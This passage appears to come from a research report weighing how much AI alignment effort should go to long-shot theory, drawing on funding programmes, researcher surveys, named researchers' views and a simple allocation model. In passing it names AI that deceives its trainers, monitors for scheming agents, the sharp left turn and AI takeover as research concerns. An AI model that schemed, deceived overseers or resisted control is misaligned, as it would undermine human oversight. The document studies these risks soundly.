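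ARIA also planned to fund machine learning and trials in industry, so counting the full £59 million would overstate its spending on theory. Even a quarter of that would be almost £15 million, over half of the Alignment Project's total funding. ARIA mostly pays researchers who work elsewhere, so the one person in McAleese's count doesn't indicate the programme's size.

Smaller funds often support people before it is clear which kind of research they will do. In June 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many grants to individuals, gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, a training scheme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Some mentors on such schemes do theory and others run experiments, so the grant doesn't fit wholly in either category. The next month the fund made a smaller grant that is easy to classify as theory. It spent $72,000 on a retreat for the winners of a contest on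 eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.

Other programmes leave no obvious place for theoretical work such as agent foundations. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, reports grants totalling more than $5 million to 11 recipients. It awarded them through calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. One recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect scheming in AI agents.

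### Why calls and awards give different answers

An open call shows what a funder would accept. The awards also depend on who applied and how good their proposals were, so a funder can be keen on theory and still fund very little of it.

The Alignment Project's numbers illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose 40 of its 800 applications had been for long-shot theory (the 40 is invented). If UK AISI had accepted them at the same rate as the others, three would have won, giving long-shot theory 5% of the 60 awards. To raise that share to 20%, UK AISI would have had to fund 12 of the 40, an acceptance rate of 30%, compared with about 6% for everyone else. A funder who wanted a 20% share would therefore have to favour theory heavily or find many more theorists.

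The wording of a call also affects who applies. Open Philanthropy described its 2025 call as partly an experiment to measure demand for safety funding. But it had told people to avoid the areas marked with daggers if they could, so a shortage of theory applications would not have shown a shortage of theorists. UK AISI, by contrast, encouraged applications by writing its questions for particular disciplines. The Alignment Project attracted economists at Yale and MIT, who are unlikely to appear in a count of staff at AI safety organizations. Recruiting them increases the amount of theory without taking anyone away from experiments on language models.

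The short application window probably matters too. UK AISI's *How to apply* gave applicants six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September 2025, to submit their first proposals. That is enough time for someone with a project already in mind, but an academic new to alignment would have had to find a promising question quickly. A second round might have brought in more newcomers, so the 60 awards may understate how much theory such a programme could eventually support.

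The table gives the figures for each programme, with the method behind each share. All the shares are implied.

| Programme | Date | Total | Theory's share | How the share was obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI | 2016–2020 | $14.6 million | About 3% of its AI-risk grants | MIRI grants divided by the $450 million awarded by May 2025 |
| Open Philanthropy's deep-learning grants | April 2022 | $16.6 million | Close to 0% for long-shot theory | Inferred from the condition that projects work with deep learning |
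| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | From 2024 | £59 million | Unknown, but well below 100% | The budget also covers machine learning and industrial trials |
| Open Philanthropy's open call | 2025 | About $40 million planned | 10% of areas for long-shot theory, up to 19% for all theory | Count of the 21 areas, not of money |
| Alignment Project | 2025–2026 | £27 million | At least 3.3% of awards for all theory, at least 1.7% for long-shot theory | Two theory projects, one of them a long shot, out of 60 awards |

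## What do surveys of researchers say about theory?

Respondents to the two most relevant surveys, from 2024 and 2025, rated theory below most empirical research. These ratings are more direct evidence of which work researchers find promising than head-counts or grants, which depend partly on who applied and what employers needed. But nobody asked respondents what share of effort theory should receive, and a funder could use the ratings to justify giving theory nothing or about 6% of the money.

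### AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers

AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research, ran two surveys in early 2024. One covered about 125 alignment researchers, and the other covered about 250 people in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes both, and *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the researchers' answers separately.

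The researchers rated how promising they found different research directions, on a five-point scale. AE Studio took the directions from the 2023 edition of the review that Arb Research now publishes. From most to least promising, the respondents' order was:

1. evaluations and interpretability
2. ways of controlling a model, such as removing deception, editing the model or making its goals robust
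3. getting AI to solve the alignment problem
4. theory, including provably safe architectures and corrigibility

Respondents also predicted how other researchers would answer, and they got this order right. So theory's low standing was common knowledge in the field.

AE Studio asked the same people whether current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), and the most common answer was "somewhat disagree". They also generally disagreed that current research covers the plausible approaches well. More than 55% wanted the field to draw on more disciplines, and more than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically.

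The survey's theory category follows the 2023 review, so it is broader than long-shot theory. It is also coarse. In at least one question, respondents gave a single rating to a whole group of methods for controlling AI. If the theory question worked the same way, someone who thought agent foundations was promising and provably safe architectures were not had to combine both opinions into one rating.

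### Why theory can be unpopular in a field that is off track

Researchers can consistently believe that the field is failing and be least interested in the work that departs furthest from its current methods, because these answers came from different questions. Respondents compared approaches with one another when they rated promise, but judged whether all the approaches together would be enough when they said whether the field was on track. Suppose a researcher gives interpretability a 15% chance of solving alignment, theory a 2% chance, and some untried approach a 10% chance (all three figures are invented). This researcher would rate interpretability far above theory, deny that the field is on track, and complain that it covers the options poorly.

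The complaint about coverage is only weak evidence for theory, since the missing approaches could be empirical. In their written answers, several respondents asked for more cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists. Some thought the field neglected brain-like AI, which is a long shot. AE Studio summarised these answers with a language model and then chose the main points itself, so those points are a rough guide to what respondents wanted.

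AE Studio suspects that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because these offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. It calls them "something of a local optimum", meaning that they beat the nearby alternatives but aren't the best strategy overall. Those incentives may sway some researchers, but a simpler explanation is that most respondents thought these approaches were more likely to work.

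AE Studio's advice not to abandon theory because of the survey supports its own programme. The company says openly that it is excited about neglected approaches to alignment, and that these would probably all fall into the unpopular theory category. The survey's low rating of theory is more credible than this advice, because AE Studio would have wanted a higher one.

Impatience about AI doesn't fully explain the low rating either. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, which left some time for slow research. AE Studio found that people who preferred a small sum of money soon to a larger sum later were slightly more likely to support theory (r = 0.19, p = 0.03). This is surprising, since theory takes a long time to produce results. AE Studio suggests that these people feel less urgency about alignment. But the correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation in support,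 and in an exploratory study with many comparisons it could easily be chance.

Some researchers have become much more optimistic since 2024. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. If many others have also become more optimistic, a survey today would show less pessimism about the field and probably less support for long-shot research. Transformer itself considers some of the biggest problems far from solved.

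### Who answered AE Studio

AE Studio recruited almost all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Its original call, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, described the survey as short and anonymous, and AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. A response rate can't be calculated because there is no list of people invited.

The donations show where some of the respondents came from. AE Studio made 93 donations of $40 for the alignment survey, $3,720 in total, and 37 of them went to AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting out in the field. One respondent, Williams, heard about the survey in the camp's online chat and wanted the $40 to go to the camp because its funding was in doubt, but was unsure of qualifying as an "alignment researcher". Only 7 of the 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp, though others may have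 been involved without saying so.

A commenter who had quit the survey halfway guessed that the respondents were junior and only loosely involved in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% of them had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Both descriptions seem partly right. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more, but 18% were leading or helping to lead an organization.

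Few of the respondents can have been theorists. If theorists made up 2.3% of the sample, the same share as in McAleese's count, there were about three. Respondents named some theoretical groups as employers, such as the Causal Incentives Working Group, but not MIRI or the Alignment Research Center. So the survey mostly records the views of empirical researchers, who have less reason than theorists to defend theory but also know less about it.

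MATS, a training program formerly called SERI MATS, reported in a comment that its applicants and prospective mentors for summer 2024 had priorities similar to those of this sample. They most preferred work on understanding existing models, followed by work on controlling AI or getting AI to solve alignment, and then theory, such as agent foundations.

AE Studio has published the anonymised answers and its code as *Alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can check how much the results depend on who counts as a researcher. AE Studio reports that its main findings hold under stricter criteria. The criteria clearly matter for some questions. Williams found that about 55% of respondents with a published paper supported a pause, compared with about 75% of those without one.

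### The IAPS survey

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked narrower questions about many more kinds of research in *Expert Survey*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers, starting with lead authors of notable papers in each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated at least one area.

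Each respondent chose the categories that matched their expertise, then marked their agreement with two statements about every area on a scale from 1 to 5:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

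O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance rating by its average tractability rating to get a score out of 25, which they call "promise". They ranked only the 76 areas with at least three ratings on both questions. The 29 they dropped include all four areas on systems other than language models: robotics, computer vision, reinforcement learning outside language models, and whole-brain emulation (copying a human brain in software). The ranking is therefore little help to someone who expects the most powerful AI to be built in one of these ways.

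The table shows the six areas in the category "theoretical foundations and provable safety", along with the top-ranked area and one from interpretability. The number of raters is in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 1 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 | 39 |
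| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 | 45 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) | 11.84 | 53 |
| Formal verification | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.80 | 54 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 | 59 |
| Causal incentives | 2.90 (10) | 2.90 (10) | 8.41 | 71 |
| Control theory | 3.09 (11) | 2.60 (10) | 8.04 | 72 |

Researchers in the top area try to forecast which new abilities will appear as models grow. Embedded agency is the core of agent foundations, and decision theory is closely related to it. Both averaged between 3 ("neutral") and 4 ("agree"), so their raters leaned slightly towards thinking them useful. They rank low because raters of other areas were more enthusiastic.

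Mathematical theories of how networks learn did even worse. One such area, the implicit bias of optimisation algorithms, came 75th with a score of 6.22, though only three people rated it. It overlaps with the study of inductive biases in Open Philanthropy's call.

Small numbers of raters also make the top of the ranking unstable. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its score would have dropped to 19.13 and it would have tied for fourth place. The six theory areas had 10 to 12 raters each, so their scores are more reliable than the top-ranked area's.

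Those raters had also chosen the theory category as one they knew about, and they made up more than a fifth of the sample. Their low scores are therefore harder to dismiss than those in AE Studio's survey, where few theorists can have taken part. But the category combines agent foundations with subjects such as control theory, the mathematics engineers use to keep machines stable. An expert on verified controllers may have rated embedded agency without having worked on it, and because the survey was anonymous, there is no way to check.

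Experts disagreed more about verifiable architectures than about any other area. The survey's description of this area included "guaranteed safe AI". The ratings had a variance of 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, compared with 0.38 and 0.20 for detecting hidden capabilities in models, the area with the most agreement. The average tractability rating was 3.33, and a variance of 2.97 around that average is possible only if at least one rater chose 1 and at least one chose 5, so there was both strong support and strong opposition that the average doesn't show. A funder looking for long shots might care more about the number of 5s than about the average.

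### Measuring progress over two years

The definition of tractability counts against slow research. Someone who expects an area to succeed after 15 years of steady funding, but to show little in the first five, should disagree that $10 million would bring measurable progress in two years. O'Brien and colleagues wanted results that funders could act on soon, and they warn that their definitions may have disadvantaged long-term approaches.

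Respondents gave eliciting latent knowledge, for example, 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for tractability. If its tractability had equalled its importance, its score would have been 18.06 instead of 13.81, and it would have tied for 9th place instead of coming 39th. O'Brien and colleagues list it among nine areas that are important but hard to advance at this scale, and suggest that such work may need larger, multi-year programmes.

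None of the six theory areas is on that list. The gap between importance and tractability is 0.5 for decision theory and 0.46 for embedded agency, about half the gap for latent knowledge. The two-year limit explains little of decision theory's low rank, because 50 of the other 75 areas scored higher on importance alone. Even a perfect 5 for tractability would have raised its score only to 18.5, or seventh place. So most of these experts doubted how much agent foundations would help if it succeeded, rather than seeing it as vital work that needs more time.

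Those doubts depend on how O'Brien and colleagues defined severe harm. An accident that kills 101 people and the extinction of humanity both count, and smaller accidents and deliberate misuse are probably much more likely than extinction. Research that would prevent only the very worst outcomes might therefore do little to reduce the overall risk of severe harm, in which case even someone who thinks it is our best protection against extinction would rate its importance low. Many people support agent foundations because of the worst outcomes, so a question about extinction alone might have raised its rating, though we can't tell from these answers by how much.

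The $10 million budget may also have lowered theory's tractability rating. If a theorist costs $150,000 a year, the money would pay for 33 theorists for two years, more than twice the 14 in McAleese's count. A rater could think theory makes good progress for its size and still doubt that anyone could find 33 more people able to do it. The same sum would be a modest addition to research on evaluations, where many more people already have the skills. We can't tell from the ratings whether theory lacks researchers or solvable problems, so they are only part of the evidence on how much extra effort would achieve.

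### Turning ratings into shares

Suppose a funder accepts every IAPS score and wants to divide a budget among the 76 areas. The scores do not determine the division, because the funder still needs a rule for turning them into money. Three simple rules give these shares:

| Rule | Areas funded | All six theory areas | Decision theory and embedded agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund only the top area | 1 | 0% | 0% |
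| Fund areas that score at least 4 on both scales | 15 | 0% | 0% |
| Fund every area in proportion to its score | 76 | 6.2% | 2.2% |

Under the top-area rule, all the money goes to forecasting emergent abilities. This makes sense only if the funder is confident in the ranking and the area can use the whole budget well. Neither is true here, since three or four people determined which area ranked first, and any single area would run out of good projects if the budget were large enough.

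The threshold rule treats an average of 4, or "agree", as a pass. O'Brien and colleagues intended to use it for their list of the 15 most promising areas, but two of the listed areas score below 4 on tractability, and two areas that pass are missing. None of the 15 areas that actually pass is in the theory category. Among the theory areas, verifiable architectures comes closest on importance, at 3.92, but it falls 0.67 short on tractability.

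If a funder divided money in proportion to score, every area would get some. The six theory areas would get 6.2% (64.11 of the 1,038.15 total across all 76 scores). Decision theory and embedded agency would together get 2.2% (22.80). Adding verifiable architectures, the most ambitious of the other four, would bring the share to 3.5%, and these three areas are probably the best match for long-shot theory. If the funder counted the four areas on the theory of deep learning along with the original six, theory would get 8.7%.

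The 2.2% for the two agent-foundations areas is close to the 2.3% of researchers who now work on long-shot theory, but this is a coincidence. An equal split that ignored the ratings would give the six theory areas 7.9% and the two agent-foundations areas 2.6%. The scores reduce these shares only slightly, so theory's share depends mainly on how many theory areas are on the list. If O'Brien and colleagues had divided embedded agency into three areas, each with the same score, theory's share would have risen from 6.2% to 8.1%.

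Theory's share also depends on how the survey grouped the areas. One of the 15 areas that pass the threshold, transparency and communication between AI agents, includes how agents cooperate when they can read each other's code and how they reason about others similar to themselves. Much of this is game theory and decision theory, but it belongs to the multi-agent category, whose raters gave the area 17.0. Decision theory scored 11.84 in the theory category. If the funder counts the multi-agent area as theory and splits the money equally among the areas that pass, theory's share under the threshold rule rises from 0% to 6.7%, though little of that has to be long-shot theory.

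A score also leaves out how much money an area already receives. A high-scoring area could already have all the researchers it can use, while a lower-ranked area may lack the money for one good project. This matters most when a funder is deciding on the next grant, which depends on what one more project would add. The question about an extra $10 million partly addresses this, but respondents did not say how much funding they thought each area already had.

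### Surveys since mid-2025

No survey since mid-2025 seems to have asked researchers what percentage of effort should go to theory. The closest is *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which reports answers from 59 attendees of a meeting on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In February 2026 the organisers asked them whether various risks and fields should receive more or fewer resources, but not how much more or less.

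Respondents could also pick up to three of 14 fields to receive significantly more resources. Technical AI safety research came 10th, chosen by 15%, while advocacy and policy were near the top. The list did not separate theory from experiments, so the result doesn't show how much of technical research should be theory. It does suggest that many of these leaders would put extra resources into something other than technical research.

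Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk that misaligned AI takes over, with an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Almost all of this lean came from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards spending more. But as one commenter pointed out, respondents may have understood the question differently, with some wanting every field to grow and others assuming a fixed total budget.

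The same commenter thought the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed several schools of thought outside the meeting's main one, including the one around MIRI. A meeting with few people from MIRI's school would probably underrepresent support for theory.

More than 20 experts helped choose and rank the priorities in *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Its measure of cost-effectiveness combined each priority's importance, the effort it would require, and how far other people were already addressing it. The IAPS score leaves out this last factor. The exercise did not cover alignment theory. A similar one that did might rank theory higher than O'Brien and colleagues' respondents did, since so few people work on it, but only if the experts also thought that more effort would help.

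Some forum polls from 2026 do ask for percentages, but under their instructions the percentage is how confident a person is that a statement is true. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* includes the statement that research on how language models learn is underrated compared with work on instilling specific behaviours, and gives the example of singular learning theory, the mathematics behind developmental interpretability. Someone who answers 80% thinks this research is probably underrated, but could still want only 3% of the field's researchers to work on it.

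## What shares have researchers proposed?

No prominent alignment researcher seems to have published a percentage for theory. Those who have written about the balance use phrases such as "vast majority" and "far more effort", and only Nate Soares of MIRI gives a number of people from which one can calculate a share. Richard Ngo, Steven Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Jan Leike of Anthropic and Buck Shlegeris don't seem to have proposed a share, even in words. It is hard to infer what they would recommend from their own jobs, since a theorist can believe that the next person should do something else, as *My research agenda in agent foundations* shows.

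### Mostly experiments

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, expected theory to play the smallest role. In a forum discussion in 2022, she wrote that "the vast majority of technical work needed to reduce AI takeover risk is empirical". She meant that experiments would need most of the person-hours and deserve most of the credit. She was sceptical of nearly all the theory she had seen. The main exception was the Alignment Research Center's work, and she noted that its founder, Paul Christiano, is her husband.

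"Vast majority" could cover a wide range of shares. If it means 90%, a figure chosen here only for illustration, theory should get 10% of the work, more than four times the 2.3% of researchers in McAleese's count. Someone could therefore agree with Cotra and still want many more theorists. Cotra tends to prefer experimenters, at least among researchers who share her view of the problem. She added that condition because she thinks much of the existing empirical work focuses on less important difficulties.

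One critic answered that theorists had identified the problem and worked out why alignment is hard, and that anyone who considers it a global priority should value the work that persuaded them. The critic also thought that five years of empirical alignment research had mostly made AI more capable.

Cotra replied that describing a problem is different from solving it. She credited early writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom with making people aware of the danger, but she valued attempts at a solution, such as logical induction and embedded agency, much less. She compared the early writers to a founding chief executive, who tends to end up with about 10% of a large company. That figure refers to credit for past work, not to the share of future researchers who should be theorists.

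Cotra and her critic were partly answering different questions. She was describing all the work still to come, while the critic accepted that there would eventually be a lot of empirical work but objected to what the field was doing in 2022. Another participant made the same distinction with a comparison to optics, saying that a young science may need theory first even though most of the work on optics came after 1800.

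Cotra's comment soon had an agreement score of −16. But only three people had voted, and the forum gives some users' votes much more weight than others', so the score is weak evidence of what most researchers thought.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, complained in 2023 that many alignment researchers were doing "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML [machine learning] models". Nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often through crude tricks, and he expected alignment to progress the same way. He thought most of the rest of the field was doing vaguely related work or developing techniques that would fail on superhuman systems. His claim that many researchers were doing theory is hard to reconcile with the head-counts, although theorists probably made up more of the field before MIRI gave up theory.

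Aschenbrenner wanted theorists to keep working and the best machine-learning researchers to join the field, with projects costing billions of dollars. If these recruits made the field ten times larger and every theorist stayed, theory's average share would fall from 2.3% to 0.23% without anyone cutting a theory budget. He also wanted researchers to do some conceptual thinking first, to find methods that might still work when people can no longer supervise an AI, and then test those methods on current models.

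### Theory that depends on experiments

Daniel Filan, who interviews alignment researchers for a podcast, suggested an order of work instead of a share. In a note from late 2024, to which he says he gave less than an hour of thought, he wrote that "thinking about theory alone has not been practical". He suggested that researchers first study how neural networks behave and work internally in situations that matter for alignment, then build a theory from the concepts they find. Ideally, they would finish by proving theorems, for example that a model will never become deceptive under certain conditions.

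Filan bases his plan on the history of the study of heat. Engineers had steam engines before anyone knew that temperature and entropy were the quantities to track, and statistical mechanics came last. Under this plan, theory's share would start low and rise, the reverse of the optics comparison. Filan acknowledges that theory without experiments has helped people foresee some problems, such as an AI that deceives its trainers. One commenter agreed with the plan but thought most theory should now be close to applications, because there may be little time.

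In *The Plan* (2021), John Wentworth expects most of the effort on "understanding" to go into making theories work in practice. He thinks this is very hard only the first few times. For example, once engineers had one working field-effect transistor, they could invent other solid-state devices without much new theory. He counts the practical work as fundamental research, because people whose theory fails in practice are still confused.

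Wentworth describes a majority of one kind of research, and he doesn't say what share of the whole field that kind represents. His categories also don't match Cotra's. If a team spent a year looking for natural latents inside a language model, he could count the year as work on understanding and she could count it as empirical work.

### More theory alongside experiments

David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, argued in a 2023 essay for funding mathematical research as well as urgent work on language models. He wanted to add theory without taking resources from experiments, because he thought it would be "foolish to abandon or short-change" work that the coming decade depends on. He believed this was possible because language-model safety was no longer very short of money, and because not everyone suited to mathematics was equally suited to machine learning. If he was wrong on either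 point, funding a theorist would mean giving up some empirical work.

Manheim had three main reasons for the extra spending: theory can guide experiments, powerful AI may take longer than people expect, and methods that align the first human-level systems may fail on much more capable ones. A mathematician who commented on the essay described alignment as a series of waves, each harder to foresee than the last. He thought it would be foolish to prepare only for the first three waves and not the fourth.

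Other commenters questioned Manheim's claim that theory guides experiments, because the essay contained no examples. He then offered interpretability research on deception as one example. The other was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training. He traced this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. A critic objected that the early work on both problems was conceptual, not mathematical. This objection weakens the case for hiring mathematicians, but not the case for long-shot theory, which includes conceptual research.

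Christiano took a similar position in June 2026, in reply to *PSA*, a short forum post that originally claimed almost nobody was working on alignment. He thinks machine-learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists are "predictably underrating more scalable and foundational work". He uses "scalable" to mean methods that would keep working however capable AI became. Simpler methods might break down during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, or might never work very well.

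Yet Christiano also thinks it would be "a huge mistake" to dismiss the incremental research that most people do, because many lessons from current models should still apply to much stronger ones. He would like more theory but doesn't say how much more. He also has a stake in the question, because he founded one of the few organizations that do this kind of theory.

Two proposals from 2026 start from what AI can now do for researchers. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that AI is quickly taking over the technical execution of research, so the field should "stop funding for implementation capacity". He sees the scarce skills as formalisation (turning a vague worry into a precise question) and judging which questions matter. In March 2026, he doubted that AI could replace people at this within 18 months. This is a strong recommendation about what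 to fund next, but it doesn't necessarily favour long-shot theory, because an experiment on sycophancy also requires someone to formalise a vague worry.

Resolution's *Sequent scale and automation* (2026) is more favourable to theory. Researchers from UK AISI and Timaeus launched Resolution, a non-profit originally named Sequent, in June 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, describes its programme as a portfolio of "under-resourced research bets". Resolution complains that safety research at AI companies has collapsed into "too few total bets, most of which are purely empirical".

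Resolution argues that theory becomes more useful when AI does much of the research. Automated researchers can produce results faster than people can tell real progress from apparent progress. Experiments can reject some false results and proofs can reject others, so a team that uses both can safely run more AI research in parallel. Resolution claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for choosing which automated research to pursue. But it accepts that its own proofs will cover only simplified cases, that an experiment could always add some confidence, and that all its bets could fail.

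Resolution aims for 40 to 80 full-time equivalents within two years, roughly three to six times the 14 long-shot theorists in McAleese's count. Many of them will be engineers or empirical researchers, so the plan doesn't imply a particular share for theory. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

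The grant to Resolution is four times what Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, expected to spend on its whole 2025 call. It is not clear evidence that the funder now wants more theory in general, because Resolution has the strong record and the link to experiments that the funder already looked for in long shots.

### The case that most plans miss the problem

Nate Soares, who was running MIRI at the time, argued in 2022 that most alignment research avoids the hardest problem. He expects an AI's abilities to extend quite suddenly to situations far outside its training while its good behaviour does not, which he calls the sharp left turn. A plan to train AI to be truthful, for instance, doesn't explain why truthfulness would persist through this change when other desirable properties would not. He judges that "the large majority" of the field, weighted by person-hours, isn't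 trying to solve the problems he expects to be fatal.

This doesn't mean he wants a large majority of the field to do theory. He sorts plans by whether they would solve the problem if they worked, and some empirical plans could meet that standard. For example, he strongly supports more interpretability research, although he thinks its present targets are too modest. He considers one theoretical proposal, Wentworth's programme on natural abstractions, better than most. He doesn't expect it to succeed but thinks success would solve a large part of the problem.

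The closest thing to a numerical proposal is in his comments on a few theorists supported by MIRI, including Kosoy. If research like theirs continued at the pace of the previous decade, he would expect it to take a century to explain minds well enough to align them. He wonders whether the odds would improve with "fifty people trying that sort of thing, instead of 3–6". McAleese put the technical field at about 300 people in 2022, so three to six would have been 1% to 2% of it. Fifty would have been about 14% if the extra theorists had come from outside the field.

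Soares offered the fifty as an illustration and didn't claim it would be enough. In a separate essay he wrote that this kind of research "deserves far more effort", but that he was far too pessimistic about it to want humanity to rely on it alone.

One commenter on *PSA* seems to want no experiments on aligning superintelligence. Testing an alignment method on a superintelligence would require building one first, which the commenter expects would kill everyone. The commenter thinks theory will probably fail too, but that it is the better option. Another commenter rejects the choice between theory and such experiments, because experiments on weaker systems may also teach people something about stronger ones.

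The table runs roughly from least theory to most. The middle of the order is uncertain because few of these people compared theory with the whole field.

| Who | Date | Wording | Which share it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2022 | "vast majority" of the work is empirical | Average, over all future work |
| Aschenbrenner | 2023 | Too much "blue-sky theory" | Marginal, mainly new machine-learning recruits |
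| Filan | 2024 | Theory alone "has not been practical" | Neither, because he proposes an order of work |
| Wentworth | 2021 | "the majority" of understanding work goes into practice | Average, within one kind of research |
| Africa | 2026 | "stop funding for implementation capacity" | Marginal |
| Christiano | 2026 | Others are "underrating" foundational work | Marginal |
| Manheim | 2023 | Don't "short-change" urgent work | Marginal |
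| Resolution | 2026 | "too few total bets" at AI companies | Marginal |
| Soares | 2022 | "fifty people" instead of "3–6" | A head-count, about 14% of the field in 2022 |

### Who has changed their mind

The clearest reversal is at MIRI. By 2023 Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of agent foundations, thought too little time was left for this research to have a significant effect, and the institute turned to policy the following year. A commenter on *PSA* quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI as saying that the institute still has "a very small alignment research team" but mainly tries to gain more time for solving the problem. Soares could still be right about what is wrong with the field, but the organization he ran no longer puts most of its effort into the solution he suggested.

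After years of work on the theory of how AI could extend human values to new situations, Stuart Armstrong had already started testing his ideas in experiments on simple image classifiers. In an email that Soares reproduces, Armstrong concludes that philosophy and mathematics were useful but have "(temporarily?) run their course". He expected the experiments to lead to new theory.

Christiano's position has been more stable. In 2026 he quoted his own statement from ten years earlier that "prosaic AGI" should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He meant human-level AI that developers could build without new ideas about how intelligence works. He quoted the statement to show that people can do theory while expecting AI to look much like today's language models. He also thinks incremental research naturally becomes more attractive as AI improves, because the faults of current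 systems increasingly resemble the ones he worries about in the long run.

Cotra, Aschenbrenner and Manheim don't seem to have published updated views on the balance. But their comments are three or four years old, and AI has changed so much since then that they may have changed their minds.

### What they really disagree about

Definitions explain much of the dispute over *PSA*. The post counts only the Alignment Research Center, probably Resolution, parts of Google DeepMind and scattered individuals as working on alignment. Christiano counts a few hundred people, including those who make current models behave better or develop ways to detect misalignment. *PSA* treats most of that as indirect work. If "a few hundred" means 300, Christiano's definition covers about half of the 620 people in McAleese's count. The four people at the Alignment Research Center make up less than 1% of that count.

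Both figures cover more than theory, since *PSA* includes some of Google DeepMind's work on debate and Christiano includes a lot of empirical research. The post makes no recommendation. Its two writers work on AI safety but not on alignment, and they say they are neutral about whether the small number is a mistake. After the replies, they narrowed the title to direct work on superintelligence.

Some apparent agreement is just as misleading. The training programme MATS describes its choice of research agendas as a "diverse portfolio" that might prove useful in different worlds. Almost everyone above could accept that description and still disagree about how many theorists to fund, since a portfolio could contain 1% theory or 40%.

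Cotra and Soares may favor similar shares for theory, although they sound far apart. If her "vast majority" means 90%, she would give theory 10%, compared with 14% in his illustration. They differ more about the rest of the field. Cotra expects most of the work that prevents an AI takeover to be empirical, while Soares thinks most empirical research has little to do with the main danger, so he could still consider the field badly directed even if he got his fifty theorists.

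This stems from a disagreement about whether lessons from present models will apply to far more capable ones. Christiano expects many of them to, while Soares expects the most important ones to fail at the sharp left turn. Redefining "theory" or "alignment" would not narrow this disagreement. Ngo argues in *Defining alignment research* that alignment researchers can't agree on which effects of research are good because they disagree so much about which threats are likely.

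They also disagree about the harm alignment research can do. Cotra's critic thought that empirical alignment work had sped up AI development, in which case some of it would have done more harm than good. Manheim and Soares see less risk of this in theoretical work, but there is still some. Ngo notes that MIRI kept some of its agent-foundations research secret because it might have helped people build more capable AI.

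The researchers at the two ends of the table differ little in how optimistic they are about theory. Cotra is sceptical of most of it, and Soares expected it to take a century at its old pace. Soares still wanted more theorists because he thought most other plans would fail even if they achieved everything they set out to do.

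## How much does extra effort on theory achieve?

Soares could be pessimistic about theory and still want more of it, because the sensible share of research effort for theory depends on how it compares with the alternatives. It also depends on how quickly each kind of work runs out of good opportunities as more people join. With a few simple assumptions, anyone can calculate the share their own beliefs imply. The hardest input to estimate is how much progress extra theorists would make, and the best evidence comes from programmes that have already tried adding them.

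### Turning beliefs into a share

Suppose each line of work has logarithmic returns, which means that every doubling of effort adds the same benefit. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200. Let x be theory's share of all effort, which leaves 1 − x for empirical work. Apart from a constant, the total benefit is:

a·ln(x) + b·ln(1 − x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b measure how much theory and empirical work gain from the same proportional increase in effort. A little more theory adds benefit at the rate a/x, and a little more empirical work adds it at the rate b/(1 − x). At the best split these rates are equal, because otherwise some researchers could do more good by switching. Solving for x gives theory's share:

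x = a/(a + b)

For theory, a is the product of three estimates: the chance that theory is necessary, the chance that it arrives in time, and its expected yield (how much a given proportional increase in effort would achieve if both conditions held). For empirical work, b is a single figure on the same scale. The table shows the result for two invented people.

| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
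| Chance that theory is necessary | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chance that it arrives in time | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Expected yield | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| a (the product of these) | 0.012 | 0.105 |
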